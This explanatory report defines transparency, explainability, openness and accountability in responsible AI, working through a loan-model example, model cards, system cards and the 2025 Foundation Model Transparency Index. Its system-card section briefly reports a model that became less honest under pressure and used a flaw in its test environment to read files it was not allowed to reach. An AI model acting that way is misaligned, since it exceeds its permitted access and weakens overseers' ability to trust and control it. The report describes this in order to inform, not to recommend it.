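# Transparency, Openness, Explainability and Accountability in Responsible AI: What They Mean and How They Are Put into Practice

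## Responsible AI and the principles it rests on

Responsible AI is the practice of building and using artificial intelligence under stated principles and being able to show that one has followed them. Companies, governments and research bodies have published at least two hundred sets of such principles, most of them since 2016. Transparency, explainability and accountability appear in most of these sets and openness in many, but organizations often use one of these words where others would use another. A bank that promises "transparency" may mean that it tells customers when software has assessed them, that it can show how the software reached a result, or that anyone can download the code.

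### How a model comes to refuse a loan

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, defines an AI system broadly as a machine-based system that works out from its input how to produce a prediction, a text, a recommendation or a decision. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (Kowald, Scher and colleagues, 2024) points out that this definition covers simple statistical formulas as well as the most complex products of machine learning. In machine learning, developers run a procedure that derives a rule from examples, called training data, instead of writing the rule themselves. For a rule that separates good borrowers from bad ones, the training data are past loans and whether the borrowers repaid them.

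Suppose a bank wants to estimate how likely a loan applicant is to default. A small model might use three facts: the share of income that goes to existing debts (d), the number of payments missed in the last two years (m) and the years spent in the present job (y). It combines them into a score, z = −3 + 4d + 0.6m − 0.1y, and turns the score into a probability with the formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The numbers −3, 4, 0.6 and −0.1 are the model's parameters, also called weights. The weights start at arbitrary values. To train the model, the developers apply the formula to past loans, measure how far its probabilities are from what happened, adjust each weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeat until the error stops falling. After training, the weights stay fixed and the model only applies the formula.

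An applicant who spends 40% of income on debts, has missed one payment and has held a job for two years gets a score of −1, which gives a predicted probability of default of about 27%. To turn this prediction into a decision, the bank sets a limit of 20% and refuses anyone above it, including this applicant. If the applicant had missed no payments, the formula would have given about 17% and the bank would have approved the loan. Anyone with the four weights and a calculator can work this out.

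Suppose the bank instead uses a neural network that a software company has trained on several hundred thousand past loans, with 150 facts about each borrower, including postal code. A neural network also multiplies inputs by weights and adds them up, but it does so in layers, and each layer applies a nonlinear function to the results before passing them to the next. The missed payment therefore affects the output along thousands of paths, and how much it matters depends on the other 149 facts. The network returns 27% for our applicant. The loan officer sees only that figure and refuses the loan.

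A model of this kind is a black box, meaning that its inner workings are hidden from its users or too complex for them to follow. Both are true in the bank's case, since the company keeps the weights secret and the loan officer couldn't interpret them anyway. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey of methods for explaining models, attribute the complexity to "hundreds of layers and millions of parameters", and the largest models have since grown far beyond that. But secrecy alone can make even a simple model a black box. If the company had sold the bank the four-weight formula and kept the weights secret, the applicant would know no more about how the decision was made.

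The company is the provider, the organisation that develops or markets the system. The bank is the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The applicant is the affected person, who takes no part in building or running the system but is subject to the result. Kowald and colleagues divide the life of an AI system into design, development and deployment. In this case, the company controls most of the design and development, and the bank controls the deployment. The refusal depends on both the 27% from the company's model and the bank's 20% limit, so each organisation can blame the other when the applicant complains.

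The people involved in this decision want to know different things. The applicant wants to know which facts counted against the application, whether they were correct, and what would have changed the answer. The loan officer wants to know whether to trust the figure in this case or override it. The bank's managers care less about any single applicant than about whether the model predicts well over thousands of loans and keeps the bank within the law. A regulator will want to know whether the model turns down some groups more often than others without good reason. Leaving ethnicity out of the inputs does not rule this out because, as Barredo Arrieta and colleagues note, a postal code in a credit rating can stand in for a legally protected characteristic. A page of weights would help none of these people, except perhaps a technician working for the regulator.

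### Where the term comes from

The idea of "responsible" technology is older than responsible AI. *Unravelling Responsible AI*, by Reyes-Cruz, Perez Vallejos and colleagues, traces it to responsible research and innovation, a policy approach that gained prominence with the European Union's Horizon 2020 research programme, launched in 2014. Under this approach, researchers were to think ahead about the effects of their work, involve the public in it and adjust it in response to what they heard. On this reading, responsible AI applies the same approach to one technology.

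*The Responsible AI Ecosystem* (Tollon and Vallor, 2025), a history of the field, gives a more commercial account of the label's origin. It dates the label to 2017, when AI companies and large consulting firms adopted it for their work on making products meet public expectations such as fairness, safety and privacy. The firms could have used "ethics", since an academic literature on AI ethics already existed. Tollon and Vallor suggest that "responsible" suited them better because ethics invites open questions about justice and the good life, whereas a firm can be responsible by following the right process and completing a checklist. They offer this as a possible reason, without internal documents to prove it, but it is consistent with what happened next. They cite a 2021 count by the philosopher Paul de Laat, which found that only half of 24 large technology firms with AI guidelines had taken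 any concrete steps to carry them out. By mid-2025, several firms, including Meta and Microsoft, had also disbanded responsible AI teams.

There is no agreed definition of responsible AI. Reyes-Cruz and colleagues examined twelve systematic reviews of the research and found that five never defined the term, as if readers already knew what it meant. Others used it interchangeably with "ethical AI" and "trustworthy AI".

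Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, whose survey did much to tie the term "responsible AI" to explainability, are not quite consistent in how they define it. In their introduction, it is a series of principles that an organisation must meet when it deploys AI. In their abstract, it is a methodology for using AI on a large scale "with fairness, model explainability and accountability at its core". They add privacy a few pages later, and in the conclusion they name fairness, transparency and privacy as examples. They consistently argue that explaining models is not enough, and that an organisation also has to train its staff, have developers answer a questionnaire about possible harms, provide tools to fix the problems it finds, and decide who is responsible for what.

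Responsible AI differs from a statement of good intentions because it includes ways to check the system. *A Responsible Artificial Intelligence Framework for Groundwater Modeling* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adopts a definition that relies heavily on such checks. Under this definition, an AI system is responsible if its makers and users ensure that others can audit it and that someone is accountable for it, under the rules of the field where it operates. A bank could satisfy this definition and still have a poor model, but it could not hide that for long.

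### What the guidelines have in common

Around 2018, so many organisations were publishing AI principles that researchers began to count them. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 documents, 88% of them released after 2016, and grouped their contents into eleven principles. Transparency was the most common, appearing in 73 documents, followed by justice and fairness (68), non-maleficence, or avoiding harm (60), responsibility (60) and privacy (47). No principle appeared in all 84. More than a third of the documents came from the United States and the United Kingdom, and none came from an African or South American country acting on its own.

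*Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2024) repeated the exercise with a larger sample of 200 documents from 37 countries, grouped under 17 headings. Transparency again came first, and 89.5% of the government documents included it. The boom in such documents was brief, with 64.5% dating from 2017 to 2019 and 30.5% from 2018 alone. Of all the documents, 98% contained only recommendations or voluntary commitments with no legal force.

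These figures are out of date, since most of the documents were written before today's chatbots and the AI Act. They also measure only mentions, so a company that writes the word "transparency" is counted regardless of what it does afterwards.

Even the ranking of the principles varies between surveys. Corrêa and colleagues report two smaller surveys in which accountability appeared more often than transparency. Thilo Hagendorff found accountability in 77% of his documents and transparency in 68%, while Jessica Fjeld and colleagues found accountability in 97% and transparency, counted together with explainability, in 94%. Different samples explain part of the variation, and the rest may come from how each team decided what counted as each principle.

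### The same words with different contents

Researchers who count principles must first decide which expressions belong together. In the groupings that Jobin and colleagues published, transparency includes explainability, interpretability, communication and disclosure, and responsibility includes accountability, liability and "acting with integrity". So the 73 documents counted under transparency do not all call for explanations of decisions, and some may ask only for a notice that a company uses AI. Likewise, the 60 documents counted under responsibility do not all concern accountability in the sense of having to answer to someone.

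The meaning of each heading varies widely. Under transparency, organisations that wanted more disclosure meant disclosure of source code, of the use of data, of a system's limitations, of investments in AI, or of who is responsible for it. Under responsibility and accountability, Jobin and colleagues observe that the two terms "are rarely defined". Some authors held developers responsible and others designers, institutions or the whole industry, and they disagreed on whether an AI system could itself be accountable. These differences matter to the refused applicant, because the tally counts a bank as transparent whether it explains its refusals or only publishes its investments in AI.

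Corrêa and colleagues grouped the principles differently. They joined transparency to explainability and auditability, joined accountability to liability, and put open source in a separate category with fair competition and cooperation. Their scheme therefore ties openness more to preventing monopolies than to letting people see inside a system. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, write that "explainability and openness can be collectively referred to as transparency." Yet their own framework omits openness and divides transparency into explainability and traceability, which means keeping records that let someone reconstruct how a result came about.

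One might expect official texts, with their many rounds of drafting, to settle the vocabulary. An expert group set up by the European Commission tried in 2019. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) contain seven requirements:

- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
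- societal and environmental well-being
- accountability

The group included explainability under transparency, along with traceability and telling people that they are dealing with an AI system, so it has no entry of its own. Accountability covers audits and redress, meaning a remedy for people the system has wronged. Data quality falls under privacy and data governance.

### The OECD wording

A few weeks after the expert group presented its guidelines, governments adopted the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the first intergovernmental standard on AI. The OECD is an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries. The recommendation is not legally binding, but governments that adhere to it make a political commitment to do their best to follow it. The current wording dates from May 2024.

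Under Principle 1.3, on transparency and explainability, those who build or run AI systems should provide "meaningful information, appropriate to the context" for four purposes: to give a general understanding of the systems and their limits, to let people know when they are interacting with one, to help those affected understand an output, and to let those harmed by an output challenge it. For the third purpose, they should provide plain information about the data, factors or logic behind a result only "where feasible and useful", and the provider of a black-box system could argue that providing it is neither feasible nor useful.

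Under principle 1.5, on accountability, the same organisations should be accountable for the "proper functioning" of their systems and for respecting all the other principles, according to their roles. To that end, they should keep datasets, processes and decisions traceable, so that they can analyse outputs and respond to inquiries, and they should manage risks throughout the system's life. In the loan case, the bank should tell the applicant something about the refusal under principle 1.3, while under 1.5 the bank and the software company should each keep records good enough to reconstruct the decision a year later. Principle 1.5 does not specify who may inquire or what happens if the answers are unsatisfactory.

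The OECD's explanatory pages narrow the terms further. According to *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)*, transparency "does not in general extend" to disclosing source code or sharing proprietary datasets, partly because these may be trade secrets and partly because they may be too technical to help anyone understand an outcome. This conflicts with Chen and colleagues' view that openness is half of transparency. *Accountability (Principle 1.5)* separates accountability from liability, which refers to legal consequences, and from responsibility, which can simply mean that someone caused an outcome. Jobin and colleagues, and later Corrêa and colleagues, had put accountability and liability under one heading.

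The table shows where each scheme places four things that the refused applicant might want.

| What the applicant might want | Jobin and colleagues | Corrêa and colleagues | European Commission | OECD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An explanation of the refusal | Transparency | Transparency | Transparency | Transparency and explainability |
| An audit of the model | Mostly transparency and fairness | Transparency | Accountability | Accountability |
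| Records that allow a reconstruction | No heading | No heading | Transparency | Accountability |
| A way to challenge the refusal | Justice and fairness | No heading | Accountability | Transparency and explainability |

Only the explanation consistently falls under the same principle. The means of challenging a decision, arguably what the applicant needs most, falls under fairness, accountability or transparency, depending on the list. The OECD also changed where it places records, moving traceability to accountability in its 2024 revision as "the most appropriate principle".

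This report defines its four main terms here because the lists of principles do not settle their meanings. Transparency means that people who need information about an AI system, its makers and its use can get it. Openness means that people can obtain the parts of the system, such as its weights, code and data, with permission to use, study and change them. Explainability means that someone can give an accurate account of the system or its decision that the audience can understand. Accountability means that a person or organisation must explain and justify its conduct to a body that can question it, judge it and impose consequences.

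## Transparency: what should be visible, and to whom

The word "transparency" has two nearly opposite meanings. *The ethics of information transparency* (Turilli and Floridi, 2009) notes that computer scientists often call a process transparent when its users do not notice it. In business and ethics, an organisation is transparent when it lets people see what it does. Writers on AI policy usually use the second meaning, but they disagree about what people should be able to see.

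### Four kinds of information

*From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems* (Williams, Cloete and colleagues, 2022) compares definitions of transparency from governments and other organisations. The US Department of Defense used the term to mean openness that lowers the risk of misunderstandings and accidents. A committee of the British House of Lords took it to rule out passing off a chatbot as a human or hiding that customers pay different prices. The Montreal Declaration, a Canadian statement of AI principles, included access to source code. ITechLaw, an association of technology lawyers, asked organisations to disclose when they use AI in a decision, along with its purpose, the types of data it uses and its logic.

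Most of these demands concern one of four kinds of information, and an organisation can supply any one of them without the others.

The simplest form of transparency is notice that AI is in use. A bank gives notice when it tells a loan applicant that software assessed the application. Notice is easy to give and reveals no secrets, and without it the applicant would not know to ask for more information. But it does not help the applicant judge whether a refusal was sound.

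The bank can also describe the system's purpose, limits and performance. It might say that the model predicts default on personal loans and is unreliable for people who have recently moved to the country, and report how often it is wrong. Developers often publish such facts in a short document called a model card. Accuracy figures need context, however. If 90% of borrowers repay their loans, a model that is right 90% of the time is no more accurate than a rule that predicts repayment for everyone.

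Process transparency concerns the people around the software and the choices their organisation makes. PyKale's *Process transparency*, a page from an open-source machine-learning project, covers who is accountable, which boards and managers oversee the work, and whether the organisation follows relevant standards. In the loan case, process transparency would include the bank's choice of a 20% limit, which a description of the model alone would leave out.

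Model transparency is narrower and more technical. A model is transparent in this sense if a person can understand it without added explanation. The loan formula with four weights is transparent to anyone who knows some algebra, while the neural network with 150 inputs is a black box even to experts.

The computer scientist Virginia Dignum (2017) defines transparency more widely in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, as the need to "describe, inspect and reproduce" the mechanisms by which AI systems decide and learn, and extends it to "the governance of the data used or created". This includes the provenance of the data (where they came from and what has happened to them since) and data that the system itself produces, such as the risk score that the bank now holds on every applicant.

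In the keynote lecture *Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, Dignum (2022) argues that transparency should cover data because whoever decides which data to collect and keep also has power over how the system is designed and used. For example, someone could understand every weight in the loan model without learning that its training data include only loans that banks granted, and so contain nothing about how refused applicants would have repaid.

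### Levels of model transparency

Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) divided model transparency into three levels. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues built their survey of explainable AI around the same levels, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses them to sort models.

A model is simulatable if a person can work through every step from the inputs and weights to the prediction in a reasonable time. The four-weight formula is simulatable because a person with a calculator can work out the refused applicant's 27% in a minute or two.

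Simulatability depends more on a model's size than on its type. Lipton argues that a linear model with very many inputs, or an unwieldy list of rules, can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Decision trees, which sort cases by a series of questions, are harder to classify. A tree that asks 12 yes-or-no questions in a row can have 4,096 end points, too many for anyone to survey, but reaching a result for one case takes only 12 answers. Lipton therefore suggests that there may be two kinds of simulatability, one for the whole model and one for a single prediction.

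A model is decomposable if each input, weight and calculation makes sense on its own. Suppose the bank extends its formula to 150 facts, each with its own weight, and still adds up the results. Nobody could keep 150 weights in mind, but a loan officer could look up any one of them. A weight of 0.6 for missed payments means that each missed payment multiplies the odds of default by e^0.6, or about 1.8, whatever the other 149 facts are. The neural network has no such number, because the effect of a missed payment in it depends on the other facts.

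Decomposability requires inputs that people can interpret. If one of the 150 facts is a "segment score" that the bank bought from another company without a definition, nobody can say what its weight means. The weight of a familiar input can also mislead. In Lipton's example, a model of flu risk may give vaccination a positive or negative weight, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Someone who saw only a positive weight might wrongly conclude that vaccination raises the risk of flu.

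Algorithmic transparency has two meanings in this literature. For Lipton, it concerns training, particularly whether anyone can prove that training will reach a unique solution. This can be proved for the four-weight formula, barring oddities in the data, so training on the same loans leads to the same final weights wherever they start. Neural networks have no such guarantee. Two training runs from different starting weights might produce one network that puts our applicant at 27% and another that puts them at 18%.

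Barredo Arrieta and colleagues also mention training, but they define algorithmic transparency as a user's ability to understand how the model gets from input to output. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) defines it in much the same way and gives the example of nearest-neighbour classification, in which a model treats a new case like the most similar old ones. A bank using this method would find, say, the 20 past borrowers most similar to the applicant. If five had defaulted, it would estimate the risk of default at 25% and refuse the loan. Anyone can follow this procedure, although doing it by hand would mean comparing the applicant with several hundred thousand records.

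It seems safer to treat the three levels as separate tests. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues describe them as nested, so that every simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. That holds for the four-weight formula, but not in general on Lipton's definitions. If the formula's inputs had no names, a person could still calculate the result without knowing what the inputs meant, so the formula would be simulatable but not decomposable. A neural network with a handful of weights could also be small enough to work out on paper, but it would not be algorithmically transparent if nobody could guarantee what solution its training would reach.

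Lipton also points out that humans pass none of these tests. A bank that replaces an experienced loan officer with a neural network loses no model transparency, because nobody could inspect the workings of the officer's brain.

### Three sources of opacity

In a 2016 paper on machine learning, the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three reasons why people cannot see how a system works: deliberate secrecy, a lack of technical literacy, and the scale and complexity of the model. Each reason calls for a different remedy, which may not help with the others.

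Suppose the software company uses the four-weight formula but keeps it secret. The company can solve this problem by disclosing the formula, either publicly or only to a regulator who must keep it confidential. Teaching the applicant statistics would not help while the formula remained secret.

Suppose the company publishes the formula, but the applicant has never seen an exponential function. Publishing more would not help. The applicant needs either training or someone who can read the formula for them, such as a consumer organisation or a journalist. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues similarly note that formulas of this type meet all three of their levels of transparency, but non-expert audiences may still need charts or other aids to understand them.

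The neural network is a different problem because it is too complex even for experts to interpret. If the company published all the weights and a court appointed a statistician to study them, the statistician might still be unable to say why this applicant got 27%. The remedies are technical. The bank can switch to a simpler model, use methods for explaining a complex one, or test the network from outside by submitting invented applications that differ in one fact and comparing the results.

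Policy proposals often overlook these differences when they call for the release of source code. Williams and colleagues cite the computer scientist Joshua Kroll and colleagues, who argue that releasing it is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a process is fair. Outsiders can sometimes learn what they need without the code, for example by reverse engineering, and sometimes they cannot analyse the code even when they have it. In machine learning, the code may contain only the training procedure, while the model's behaviour depends on weights stored elsewhere.

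The bank's applicant faces all three obstacles. If a law removed only the secrecy, the applicant would get a very large file of numbers but still face the other two.

### From disclosure to accountability

Many people who call for transparency hope that it will make organisations answer for what they do. Their argument depends on four premises:

1. The organisation releases accurate and relevant information.
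2. Someone able to judge the information reads it.
3. That person can act on it.
4. The organisation changes its conduct as a result.

Ananny and Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without knowing*, describe ten limitations of transparency, which between them cast doubt on every premise.

Organisations can release information in a way that hides what matters. Ananny and Crawford describe an organisation that answers a request for its records with hundreds of reams of paper, so that nobody finds the incriminating page. Information also goes out of date, because even the complete code, training data and test data show a system only at one moment. If the software company retrains its loan model every month, an applicant who wants to challenge last year's refusal needs the version in use at the time.

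Even when the disclosed information is good, there may be nobody able to interpret it. Disclosure leaves individuals to find and interpret the information themselves, and most people who have just been refused a loan have neither the time nor the training. Full access may not be enough for experts either. Ananny and Crawford report that when Google's photo software labelled Black people as gorillas, the engineers could not say precisely where the fault lay, although they had access to the entire system. The central claim of *Transparent to whom?* (Kemper and Kolkman, 2019) is that there is "no algorithmic accountability without a critical audience". This is probably the easiest problem with disclosure to fix, at least for simpler models, since one consumer group can interpret the information for thousands of applicants.

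People who understand what has been disclosed may still be unable to act on it. Suppose a journalist discovers that the loan model penalises certain postal codes. Customers could move to a better bank, but only if they could compare banks, and Ananny and Crawford doubt that competing systems will be equally visible. A regulator might intervene if the law gives it the authority.

Finally, exposure only changes an organisation that has something to lose. Ananny and Crawford give the example of data brokers, companies that trade in personal information. The industry has so far resisted calls for transparency, partly because data that has been sold on often cannot be traced to its source. When people learn of bad conduct and see it continue, they may become more cynical.

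Ananny and Crawford use examples and earlier scholarship to show that each step can fail, but they do not measure how often. They also argue that looking inside a system is the wrong aim, because an algorithmic system includes the people and institutions that use it, and understanding it requires looking across all of them. The loan case partly supports them, since the 20% limit is not in the model. But applicants sometimes need to look inside the model. If the bank recorded a missed payment by mistake, an applicant with the four-weight formula can show that the error raised the predicted risk from 17% to 27% and so changed the decision.

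In a passage that DataEthics.eu quotes, Dignum also claims that openness about a system will improve people's trust in it. Ananny and Crawford found little careful research to confirm this. People's conclusions from a disclosure depend on what it contains, and an honest account of a bad model ought to reduce their trust.

Research on accountability also suggests that disclosure is only the first step. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) adopts a three-phase division of accountability, in which an organisation gives information about its conduct, debates it with those entitled to ask, and receives their judgement, possibly with sanctions. A bank that publishes a report has completed at most the first phase. Williams and colleagues argue that transparency also depends on accountability, because a duty to be transparent will have little effect unless someone can hold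 the organisation to account for failing to meet it.

### Transparency as an enabling condition

Nine years before Ananny and Crawford's critique, Turilli and Floridi made a more modest case for transparency, to which these objections largely do not apply. They argue that transparency is a "pro-ethical condition" rather than an ethical principle in itself, meaning that it can enable or impair other principles. Much disclosed information, such as a message that new e-mail has arrived, has no ethical importance.

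On their account, some principles, such as accountability, safety, welfare and informed consent, depend on people having certain information. In 2001, for example, Ford recalled 13 million Firestone tyres that were prone to sudden blow-outs, and drivers' safety depended on the public learning of the recall. Other principles, such as privacy, anonymity and copyright, restrict the flow of information. Transparency can support these too, by letting people know what the restrictions are, as a consent form does when it states who may see a patient's data.

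Transparency undermines the same principles when the information is false, partial or excessive. Turilli and Floridi cite the energy company Enron, whose auditor, Andersen, produced accounts that were understandable but did not reflect the company's true finances. They conclude that an organisation should disclose both its information and how it produced it. For example, a bank that publishes a model's error rate should also say which loans it tested the model on and what it counted as an error.

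If disclosure is valuable because of what it enables, as this defence holds, a bank that advertises its transparency deserves little credit for publishing documents that nobody can use. The defence also leaves open who should decide what to disclose. Turilli and Floridi reject both full disclosure and complete secrecy and recommend deciding case by case, but the organisation that holds the information usually makes that decision, and it has an interest in the result.

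### The costs of disclosure

Some principles depend on information and others restrict it, so releasing information can support accountability while undermining another principle. Turilli and Floridi give the example of electronic medical records, where easier access may help researchers save lives but may also expose patients to fraud and loss of privacy. The problem is acute for the nearest-neighbour loan model. Its procedure is easy to understand, but to show the applicant how the model reached 25%, the bank would have to reveal the finances of 20 other borrowers.

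The usual commercial objection to disclosure is that it would reveal trade secrets. The software company paid for the data and the training, and a competitor who obtained the weights could offer the same model without those costs. This is a stronger reason to withhold the weights than to withhold error rates or the name of the manager who approved the system.

Disclosure can also weaken security. Lipton describes experiments in which image-recognition networks misclassified images that researchers had altered too slightly for a person to notice. An attacker who has a network's weights can find such alterations more easily than one who has to guess.

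People may also use what they learn to game the system. Lipton discusses FICO, a company that produces American credit scores. Consumers can improve the debt ratio in their score by asking for higher credit limits while spending as much as before, which makes them no more able to repay. In the four-weight formula, our applicant could lower the predicted risk to 19.8%, below the bank's limit, by reducing debt payments from 40% to 30% of income. If the applicant did this by paying off a loan from savings, the disclosure would have helped both sides. But if the applicant borrowed the money from a relative and didn't mention it, the prediction would be wrong. The danger of gaming therefore depends on how easily people can change an input without changing their real circumstances. According to Lipton, FICO and its competitor Experian acknowledge that people can manipulate scores and even offer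 advice on improving them, so they presumably consider the damage tolerable.

The usual reply to all these costs is to give different audiences different levels of access. Responsible AI UK's *Transparency Toolkit version 1.1* (2025) calls transparency "inherently relational" and advises organisations to work out who is asking and what they need to know. Williams and colleagues make a related distinction between information that an organisation "pushes" to people without a request and information that people have to "pull" from it. In the loan case, the bank might push a notice to every applicant, while the regulator pulls the weights when it has reason to look. The arrangement could look like this:

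| Audience | What it receives | What the bank can withhold from it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applicant | Notice, the facts used and those that counted most | Other borrowers' records, the full set of weights |
| Loan officer | The model's purpose, known weaknesses and error rates | The training data |
| Regulator | Weights, training data, test results and the reasons for the 20% limit, in confidence | Borrowers' names, in most cases |
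| General public | The fact that the bank uses a model, with overall refusal and error rates | Individual records, the full set of weights |

Tiered access protects privacy and trade secrets fairly well, and it sends the most technical material to the people most able to judge it. But applicants and journalists have to trust the regulator to examine that material and understand it. The boundaries between tiers are also open to dispute, because a company can label embarrassing test results confidential as easily as valuable model weights. *Reclaiming transparency* (Busuioc, Curtin and Almada, 2022) contested the "logics of secrecy" in the European Union's AI Act while the Act was still a draft. If a company may decide what counts as a trade secret, tiered access protects whatever it prefers to hide, unless a regulator or a court can overrule it.

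## How AI developers and governments disclose information

Most of what outsiders know about an AI model comes from documents its developer wrote, usually without being legally required to. The oldest common format for these documents is the model card.

### From model cards to system cards

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed that developers publish a record of one or two pages with every model they release. Researchers had by then found systematic errors in several commercial products, including face recognition that worked worse for darker-skinned women, but only after people were using them. A model card has nine sections:

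- model details (who built the model, when, and which version it is)
- intended use, including uses to avoid
- factors that may affect performance, such as a person's age or the quality of a camera
- metrics, including any decision threshold and the reason for it
- evaluation data
- training data
- quantitative analyses, meaning the test results
- ethical considerations
- caveats and recommendations

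The main innovation was to break the test results down by group and by combinations of groups. Suppose the loan model wrongly refuses 5% of reliable young women and reliable older men, but 15% of reliable older women and reliable young men, and that the four groups are equally large. The error rate is then 10% for women, men, the young and the old, and only the combined figures show a problem. Mitchell and colleagues cite a 1976 lawsuit in which Black women accused General Motors of discrimination. The judges rejected the claim because the company hired many women and many Black people, but the women were white secretaries and the Black people were male factory workers.

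One of the paper's two sample cards describes a program that detects smiles in photographs. The program missed more smiles among men than among women, and when it reported a smile on an older man, it was wrong unusually often. The other card covers two versions of a program that scores online comments for toxicity. The first version performed badly on sentences containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the later one did much better. Such differences between versions are a good reason to write a new card for every release.

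The section on training data was the weakest part of model cards from the start. Developers whose data are proprietary may give only basic facts, such as how the data are distributed across groups. The format also lets developers choose tests that flatter their models. Mitchell and colleagues warn that a card's accuracy "relies on the integrity of the creator(s)" and also recommend outside audits. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), an analysis of about 32,000 cards, found that they had a moderate effect on how often people downloaded a model, which gives developers some commercial reason to write them.

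A two-page document can adequately describe a smile detector, but not a chatbot that people use for thousands of purposes. A chatbot's behaviour also depends on the instructions and filters its developer puts around the model. The large laboratories therefore publish system cards, which cover both the model and these safeguards and include tests for dangerous abilities.

### A system card from 2026

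Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, is more than 200 pages long. The two products have the same weights. Fable 5.1 is available to everyone and has filters that block some requests about biology and hacking, while Mythos 5.1 has looser filters and is available only to vetted users. Anthropic notes which of the two it used for each test.

Test results take up most of the document. About 30 pages cover catastrophic risks, such as help with chemical and biological weapons, and another 14 cover hacking. Almost 50 pages cover alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developers intend, and 40 cover abilities such as programming and mathematics. Anthropic also devotes 27 pages to the model's possible welfare.

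Some of the results are unflattering, and a purely promotional document would not have included them. Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low", because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests made it less certain. It reports that the model is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models and responds badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often. During a test by an outside partner, the model used a flaw in its closed test environment to read files it was not supposed to reach.

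Anthropic discloses far less about how it made the model. The section on training data fills less than a page. It lists the kinds of sources used (the public internet, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models), describes the company's web crawler, and gives the model's knowledge cutoff as June 2026. It gives no figures for the amount of data, the size of the model, or the computing power and energy used in training. A novelist could not find out from this section whether the model had learned from her books. Anthropic also ran most of the tests itself, although it brought in some outside evaluators.

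Length is a problem too. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the forum LessWrong by someone who regularly reads these documents, admits that its writer skipped parts of the 319-page card for the previous version. Anthropic corrected that earlier *System Card* (2026) two days after publication, partly because some charts had the wrong product name. It listed the corrections at the front, which at least lets readers see what changed.

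Each laboratory also chooses its own tests. For example, OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour roughly half as often as Sol, another OpenAI model, in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Other laboratories can't run the same test because they don't have those tasks, so comparing companies requires someone to ask all of them the same questions.

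### How the Transparency Index works

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how transparent companies are about their foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and adapted to many uses. Researchers at Stanford and other universities have published three editions since 2023. The latest, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators worth one point each. Thirty-four indicators cover what goes into a model, such as data, computing power and labour. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its abilities, risks and release, and 36 cover what happens after release, such as who uses the model and how the company enforces its rules.

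A company earns points for disclosing information, whatever that information shows. A company that publishes a large carbon footprint gets the same point as one that publishes a small footprint. A company that does not know its footprint can also earn the point by saying so and naming the supplier that has the information.

In April 2025, the researchers asked 23 companies to fill in a report on their main model, and seven agreed. The researchers wrote the reports for another six, including Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek, using websites, technical papers and regulatory filings. They also had an AI agent search the same kinds of sources. On average, for each company, the agent found additional material on 13 indicators and missed material that people had found on eight. Experts had to check the agent's findings because some looked relevant but were not.

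Two team members then scored every indicator independently. They agreed in 89.4% of cases and settled the rest by discussion. Each company received its draft scores and had a week to give a first response, in which it could dispute a score, clarify an answer or disclose something new. Many then exchanged e-mails and met with the team. This stage raised the average score by almost ten points, so a company's score partly reflects how much effort it put into the process.

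### The 2025 results

The average score was 40.69 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Who wrote the 2025 report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IBM | 64 | 95 | Company |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 | Company |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | Index team |
| Google | 47 | 41 | Company |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | Company |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | Company |
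| DeepSeek | – | 32 | Index team |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | Company |
| Alibaba | – | 26 | Index team |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | Index team |
| Midjourney | – | 14 | Index team |
| xAI | – | 14 | Index team |

IBM's 95 is the highest score in any edition. IBM earned every point for data and computing power, and it put the cost of building its model at $10 million. Most of its competitors disclosed very little on these subjects. The companies earned an average of 15% of the available points for disclosing basic properties of their training data, such as size and mix of languages, and eight of the 13 earned none. Ten companies disclosed none of the key facts about the environmental impact of training. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, so outsiders can't tell how much of a good test result comes from memorized answers.

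Anthropic justified withholding information on 27 indicators with the same sentence about proprietary information and competitive advantage. Google argued that figures for computing power could help competitors and attackers work out how it builds its models. Wan and colleagues add that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their data. IBM faces some of these pressures too, so its customers may better explain its score. The three highest-scoring companies all sell mainly to other businesses, which take on some of a model's risks when they build on it and so have reason to ask how it was made.

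### Why the average fell

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) announced the results, and its title is accurate for most of the companies. But the 17-point drop overstates the decline because the researchers changed both which companies they assessed and which questions they asked.

The average score of the nine companies in both editions fell six points, from about 55 to 49. The four newcomers averaged 21.5, and the five companies that dropped out had scored higher than the rest in 2024. The change of companies therefore accounts for about 11 points of the 17-point fall in the overall average.

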